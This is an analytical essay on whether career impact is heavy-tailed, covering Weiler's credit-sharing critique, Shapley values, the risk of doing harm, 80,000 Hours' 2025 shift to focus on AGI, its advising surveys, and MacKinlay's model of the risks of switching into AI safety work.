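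They found that it did, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which over five years makes an economy nearly 8% larger or smaller. The effect was strong in autocracies, which few readers of a career guide could expect to lead. They found no clear effect in democracies, where leaders face more constraints. Growth went down after some deaths and up after others, so this is good evidence both that one person can matter a great deal compared with their replacement and that the wrong person can do great damage.

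The evidence from science is more mixed. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, examined 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and other colleagues, followed whole fields after 452 such deaths. Collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist who died published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some of these newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge that scientist.

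Neither study measures the papers that the dead scientists would have written. Both also concern people who were already famous, so they don't show what would have happened if those people had never entered the field. Still, they suggest that a prominent person's work can partly displace other people's, and counting only the prominent person's achievements would leave this out.

### Dividing up the credit

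All of these estimates try to isolate one person's effect. Weiler (2024), in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, doubts that this makes sense. A polio vaccine does little good until governments distribute it and parents accept it. A US president can achieve very little without Congress and public support. Parents, teachers and colleagues also shaped whoever made the decision. Weiler argues that if we insisted on dividing the credit among all these people, nobody's share would be orders of magnitude larger than everyone else's.

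Weiler also worries that believing in a heavy tail can make teaching, nursing and the civil service look like a waste of talent, and that it can tempt people to drop ordinary moral rules for a big opportunity or to think that some people are worth more than others. Another of Weiler's worries is that it may discourage actions that only work when many people take them, such as voting. But in the guide, Todd argues for voting because it has a tiny chance of a huge effect.

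One commenter on Weiler's essay pointed out that there is one president and more than 500 members of Congress, so the president can matter far more than the average member without being able to act alone. Another guessed that the president's lifetime impact was between 30 and 100 times the average member's, and later leaned towards 100. Another guess was that, among people trying to do at least some good with their work, someone at the 99.99th percentile might have 100 to 10,000 times the impact of someone at the 50th, judged after the fact. The commenter who made this guess added that even an option only twice as good as the others would justify a lot of searching.

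The most effective reply came from Jeff Kaufman, who asked simply whether someone who gives $100,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities has 100 times the expected impact of someone who gives $1,000. Weiler agreed, and two weeks after publishing the essay added an appendix tentatively accepting that counterfactual impact follows a power law in some situations. Weiler still thinks that counting supporting work flattens the distribution, and that uncertainty flattens expected impact further. The point about uncertainty fits with what Daniel and Todd found about prediction.

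### Two people and 100 lives

Much of this disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. Suppose a rescue will save 100 lives if Ana and Ben both take part, and none otherwise. Without Ana, nobody survives, so her counterfactual impact is 100 lives. The same is true of Ben, so their impacts add up to 200 lives, though there were only 100 people to save.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, avoids this double counting. We imagine people joining one at a time and average what each person adds over every possible order. With Ana and Ben, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 100, so each gets (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, and the shares add up to 100.

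Now suppose Ana could save 60 lives by working alone, while Ben will turn up for the rescue whatever she does. If she joins him, 100 people will live instead of 60. She should obviously join, but if she credited herself with only half of the 100 lives, she would work alone and 40 more people would die.

We could fix this by including Ana's other option in the calculation. Alone she saves 60, Ben alone saves nobody, and together they save 100. Her Shapley value is (60 + 100) / 2 = 80, and the comparison is now correct. But to calculate it, we first had to work out the best Ana could do with and without Ben, which already answers her question.

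Counterfactual reasoning can go wrong too. Suppose Ben could also save 60 people on his own. The total number of lives saved is then:

| | Ben joins the rescue | Ben works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana joins the rescue** | 100 | 60 |
| **Ana works alone** | 60 | 120 |

If both plan to join, neither has a reason to leave alone, since the total would drop from 100 to 60. But if both left, they would save 120. To see this, they have to talk and compare joint plans. One commenter on Weiler's essay defended shares of credit for this reason, as a rough way to stop too many people from joining a project that looks worthwhile to each of them. Comparing 50 with 60 gives the right answer here, though it gave the wrong one when Ben had no alternative.

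One person's choice doesn't become less important because many others contributed to the outcome. If smallpox eradication did depend on Zhdanov, lobbying for it was worth his while, no matter how many vaccinators eradication also required.

But part of Weiler's critique still holds. Counterfactual impacts don't add up to the total, so a list of people with enormous impacts can't establish that a few people did most of the good. If a project needed every one of 1,000 people, each would have a counterfactual impact equal to the whole project's. Conversely, a vaccination campaign can easily replace any single vaccinator, so each one's counterfactual impact is small, but without any vaccinators the campaign would achieve nothing. Adding up their individual impacts would badly understate what they did together.

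The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had made a broader version of this objection in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of a book by William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with Todd. She argued that effective altruists treat the rest of the world as fixed and ask what one person can add to it, and so neglect what people can change by acting as a community, a class or a state.

80,000 Hours partly accepts this. *Doing good together* warns against "single-player thinking" and advises people working on the same problems to divide the work by comparative advantage. The guide similarly says that telling somebody else about a job can do as much good as taking it yourself, or more if they are a better fit. This is sensible advice for Ana and Ben, who share a goal and can talk to each other. It's a weaker answer to Srinivasan, who was thinking of political movements whose members mostly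 never meet. The guide does praise an organiser of one such movement, Susan B. Anthony, for work that eventually led to American women getting the vote, but other people completed that work in the 14 years after her death.

### The other tail

Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of good also apply to harm. If a few extreme successes show that huge benefits are possible, a few disasters show that huge harms are too. Donors who are bad at finding the best projects are probably also bad at weeding out the worst. And if effects are large because many factors multiply, those large effects can be harmful as well as beneficial.

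They also argue that by taking on an important project, you can crowd out somebody more competent. If you fail where that person would have succeeded, you have done as much harm as your success would have done good. Todd's own example is a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR. The patient lives but has a permanent spinal injury that the paramedics would have avoided.

A small chance of matching Nalin's impact is worth nothing in expectation if it comes with an equal chance of causing 500,000 deaths. A type of project can also be harmful overall even if nearly every example succeeds, so looking only at the typical project or the best one can give the wrong answer. If 99 projects save 10 lives each and one causes 2,000 deaths, the total is 990 − 2,000, a net loss of 1,010 lives.

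The two tails aren't necessarily equally heavy. As Todd points out, writing a bad novel wastes some time at worst. The risk is greater for people who control large budgets, set policy or shape the reputation of a young field, and these positions often look the most attractive when you only count the upside.

Todd does take this seriously in the guide, and his main example is Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours had featured Bankman-Fried on its website as someone earning money to give it away. His fortune turned out to be built on fraud at FTX, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Todd now advises against taking a seriously harmful job even if the donations seem to outweigh the damage. He tells ambitious readers to be wary of irreversible actions, to avoid anything that "a significant number of experts" think would make things a lot worse, and to set up a board with the power to stop them.

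These rules should remove some of the worst outcomes, but they're hard to combine with the rest of the chapter. Todd also says the most valuable ideas to spread aren't yet widely accepted, and notes that Martin Luther King's net favourability was −25% in 1966. A campaigner facing strong opposition has to work out whether the critics have spotted a real danger or just dislike change. The rules also don't correct the estimates of lives saved, which leave out people whose attempts to do good went badly wrong, so a reader who uses those estimates to judge what an ambitious career is worth will still get too high an answer.

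## Influence on AI safety careers

80,000 Hours applies heavy-tail reasoning to choosing a problem as well as a job. Suppose that work on one problem does 20 times as much good as equally productive work on another. Someone who is three times as productive on the less pressing problem would still do almost seven times as much good by switching. If the ratio were two instead of 20, they would do more good by staying. The advice therefore depends heavily on how 80,000 Hours ranks the problems.

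80,000 Hours has put risks from AI at the top of its priorities since 2016. In *AI safety technical research*, it recommends AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophes, as possibly the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact.

### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive soon, few people have worked on the risks, and there is still time to influence the outcome before governments settle on laws and norms. 80,000 Hours now does "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, though its older articles stay online and it still thinks some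 people should work on other things.

The original announcement said AGI was plausible by 2030. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. 80,000 Hours kept the same strategy. A later date weakens the case for urgency a little, since it leaves people more time to train, but ten years is still short compared with a 40-year career.

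One commenter on the announcement liked the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it. The commenter argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted site that covered many causes, and that smaller groups couldn't quickly replace it. They added that if AGI is close, the world needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they agree about AI. 80,000 Hours replied that it might still launch a separate site, but that it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, which didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It also counts work on pandemics and nuclear risk as part of the strategy where that work helps the arrival of AGI go well.

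The reply makes sense if 80,000 Hours is right about AI. But covering many causes also limits the harm if it is wrong, because readers who disagree with its ranking can still find good advice on the site. The old articles provide much of this benefit while they are up to date, but they will provide less as they age.

### Looking for the most promising people

80,000 Hours also acts on the view that its users differ a lot in how much good they might do. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and held 1,317 advising calls. That is about one call for every seven applications, compared with one for every three in 2020. It has raised its bar for accepting people, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and its advisers now approach some people who could soon contribute to AI safety.

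80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, mostly on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships. These generally met or beat expectations, but a 2025 analysis suggested that they weren't attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. Cost per reader wasn't enough to judge the ads, because readers have different prospects. 80,000 Hours is now cutting its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

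Selective advising only works if staff can tell who is promising, which is hard early in a career. People who had calls in 2024 rated them 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. This good score can't show whether advisers picked the right people, because those they turned away gave no ratings.

### Whom people credit

There is good evidence that 80,000 Hours influences careers. The 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, had 2,078 respondents. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% said it was important for getting involved, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections.

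These respondents chose to take part, and 18.5% of them came to the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the 59% to 53%, so recruitment through 80,000 Hours doesn't explain much of the result. A larger problem is that the survey mostly misses people who looked at effective altruism and left.

In 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy ran a more selective survey of people whose careers its advisers thought especially valuable, mostly for reducing risks to humanity's long-term future. It offered $200 for completing a questionnaire that took around three hours, and 217 of the 242 people invited responded. The high response rate limits non-response bias, but Open Philanthropy had picked these people because they seemed to be doing well. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories".

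Respondents said how much each of 34 organisations, writers and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and the matching negative scores for hindrance. 80,000 Hours was in the top group on this and other measures. The best-scoring influence got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, the team had thought it plausible that a few efforts to recruit and support people had over 100 times the impact of the rest, but Rose reports that the data looked "substantially flatter" than that.

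This is evidence against a very heavy tail, though the method would have made one look somewhat lighter. Someone whose whole career depended on an organisation could give it only ten times the points of someone it had slightly helped. The team had also listed influences that it expected to matter, which leaves out projects that reached almost nobody. The measures that count only people's biggest influences avoid the tenfold limit, and they didn't show hundredfold gaps either.

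The result is about the organisations that influence people, so careers themselves could still differ more. Open Philanthropy's advisers scored each respondent's career by its expected value, and most scores were below 100 while a few were much higher. But the advisers were guessing, under what the team called "profound uncertainty". Their scores show that people who fund careers believe expected impact is heavy-tailed, but aren't independent evidence that it is.

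In 2023 the funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey. Asya, who works on its grants for bringing people into the field, reports that 20% of the 329 respondents (66 people), who had no list to choose from, named 80,000 Hours among the four most important influences on their careers. Only university groups were named more often, at 25%. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and many of the university groups, and it used the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, so it has an interest in the results.

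People's own stories show how hard it is to divide credit among these influences. Asya describes someone called Catherine, who found 80,000 Hours before university while searching online for careers. She then read a book on effective altruism, joined the Oxford student group, made friends who worked on AI safety, and completed two fellowships. Removing any one of these might have changed her career, so each organisation could claim full credit for it, as with Ana and Ben's rescue.

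These surveys cover 80,000 Hours as a whole or its website, podcast, job board and advice, so none of them isolates the influence of Todd's chapter. Some people now come to AI safety without the guide. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes a web developer who changed direction after YouTube recommended a video from AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours launched in 2025.

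### When influence might do harm

Influencing people's careers does good only if their new careers are better than the ones they left. One former donor, who with their spouse was among 80,000 Hours' largest supporters between 2014 and 2018, accepts that its influence has been "tremendous" but doubts that it has done good on balance. The donor describes people who gave up promising work on other problems for AI jobs that suited them less. Others, the donor says, stopped thinking about donations because their careers seemed more important, then couldn't get any of the recommended jobs and ended up neither donating nor working in one of those jobs.

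The donor also reports an objection from people who do put AI first. They think 80,000 Hours has sent more people from effective altruism into AI capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, than any other organisation. If that work makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, placing someone in such a job could be worse than failing to, and a few placements could do far more harm than the rest. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that some jobs at AI companies are worth taking and others aren't, and conceded that the organisation might be wrong about this. 80,000 Hours lists working at an AI company among the roles in which people can do a lot of accidental harm.

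The surveys can't settle this. In the 2020 results, OpenAI did much better once the team gave more weight to the careers it thought most valuable. Open Philanthropy explains that OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to say their employer had increased their impact. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world less safe would count many of those answers as evidence of harm.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, only 9.6% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had a negative influence on their involvement in effective altruism, though this was the second most common answer after personal contacts (13.2%). Both figures are probably high because so many people had dealt with 80,000 Hours and with personal contacts.

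### MacKinlay's model of a career change

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (MacKinlay, 2025) works out when someone should risk a career change and whether the field benefits. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She is considering six months without pay to look for an AI safety job.

Let S be how much better the new job would be than her old one per year, with her pay, donations and impact all converted into dollars. She sees r openings a year and has a chance p of getting each. Searching costs her c a year, and she discounts the future at a rate ρ. The search is worthwhile if rpS/ρ is greater than c, so the lowest acceptable chance per application is

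p* = cρ / (rS)

In MacKinlay's example, a failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000, so c is $50,000 a year. To illustrate, suppose she sees 24 openings a year, discounts future gains at one-third a year and would gain $25,000 a year from the new job. Then p*, the chance of an offer per opening at which the search breaks even, is 2.8%. At p*, she has a 28% chance of an offer within six months, so the search will probably fail even though it breaks even on average.

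This credits Alice with all of the new job's impact. If she hadn't applied, the employer would have hired somebody else, so MacKinlay next asks how much better she would be than that person. He assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, that employers can see exactly how good each applicant is, and that applicants have no idea how they compare. The answer then depends on how impact varies among applicants.

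MacKinlay models thin tails with an exponential distribution. In this model, a successful applicant's expected counterfactual impact equals the average impact across all applicants, no matter how many there are. With 100 applicants per job, for example, the people hired are on average 5.6 times as good as the average applicant, but the best person who missed out is 4.6 times as good. In his example, that difference is too small to make up for Alice's pay cut and lost donations.

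If impact is heavy-tailed, the gap in impact between the people hired and the next-best applicants grows with the number of applicants. If the tail exponent is 2 (a lower exponent means a heavier tail), quadrupling the number of applicants doubles a successful applicant's counterfactual impact. But it also cuts each applicant's chance of success to a quarter, so the expected impact of applying halves. With thin tails, the expected impact would fall to a quarter.

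The distributions in these two cases don't differ very much. The top 1% account for 5.6% of the total under the exponential distribution and about 11% under the heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of 2. The top 1% of physicists receive 7.2% of career citations, which is between the two. So even if talent in AI safety were distributed like scientific success, it wouldn't be obvious which case applied. Employers would also have to be able to see the differences in talent when they hire.

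### Would too many people apply?

MacKinlay then compares the number of applicants that would be best for the field with the number who would choose to apply. In one heavy-tailed example, about 11,600 applicants would be best, but private incentives lead more than 178,000 to apply. He explains that the field loses Alice's donations of $18,000 a year while she searches, but one more application costs her only $690.

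That comparison looks wrong because MacKinlay sets the $690 cost of a single application against the benefit of joining the whole year's pool, which requires the full search. A failed search costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000, which is half a year of her donations. In the model, her expected counterfactual impact equals the field's gain from one more applicant. If she values a dollar of impact as much as a dollar of her own, she should therefore give up *before* the pool reaches the best size for the field.

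Too many people could still apply if they forget about the person they would displace. With thin tails and 100 applicants per job, they would overestimate their impact 5.6-fold, which more than offsets Alice's costs being 2.8 times the field's. With a tail exponent of 2, they would overestimate it only twofold. So overcrowding is mainly a worry if tails are thin or if applicants are too optimistic about their chances. MacKinlay is still right on the broader point that nobody has measured the tail or the success rates, so advisers can't tell whether they are encouraging too many people or too few.

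Some of his other assumptions make a career change look better than it is. He assumes that Alice can return to her old job if she fails, and that each application is an independent chance, although someone who doesn't suit one AI safety job probably won't suit the next. Employers also make mistakes. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with over 20 years in public health reports hearing several times that former government employees are too rigid for the field. But the model also leaves out people who create jobs by starting new organisations, and younger people usually have less to lose than Alice.

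### Competition and failed attempts

The field has become more crowded. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly 20-fold in three years. Getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Because MATS is a training programme, these figures don't measure how many people apply for each job.

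80,000 Hours' job board gives another rough indication. In 2024 it published 5,498 vacancies across all causes, and users clicked on them 961,519 times, or about 175 times each. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through the board that year and thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. Even at the higher number, there would be over 2,000 clicks for every success. An applicant's chances are much better than that, because most clicks don't lead to an application and one person can click on many jobs. The figures don't show how much better.

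Another of its programmes sends employers lists of possible candidates, and the results come closer to measuring counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours has run 491 of these searches since 2023 and knows of 24 placements that they helped bring about. In 15 cases from 2025, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied and whom it wasn't otherwise considering, which is good evidence that the search changed who got the job. To know how much good the searches did, 80,000 Hours would also need to know how much worse the next candidate was.

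Failed attempts to switch into AI safety rarely leave any record. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is an exception, a first-person account by a former software developer who had previously received some coaching from 80,000 Hours. The developer tells readers not to decide on the basis of one story and to look for a survey of people who have tried. Open Philanthropy's surveys can't serve this purpose because they selected people who had mostly succeeded.

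MacKinlay advises people to test their fit cheaply before they quit, for instance by applying for a few jobs while they still have one. A career-change grant can also serve as a test, and he thinks people rejected by a major funder should lower their estimate of their chances. Someone who remains unsure could donate the money the search would have cost, or try to get their current employer to take AI safety more seriously. He also wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach an interview and get an offer, and advisers to check their predictions against what happens to the people they advise. He has asked 80,000 Hours, among others, to tell him what is wrong with the model.
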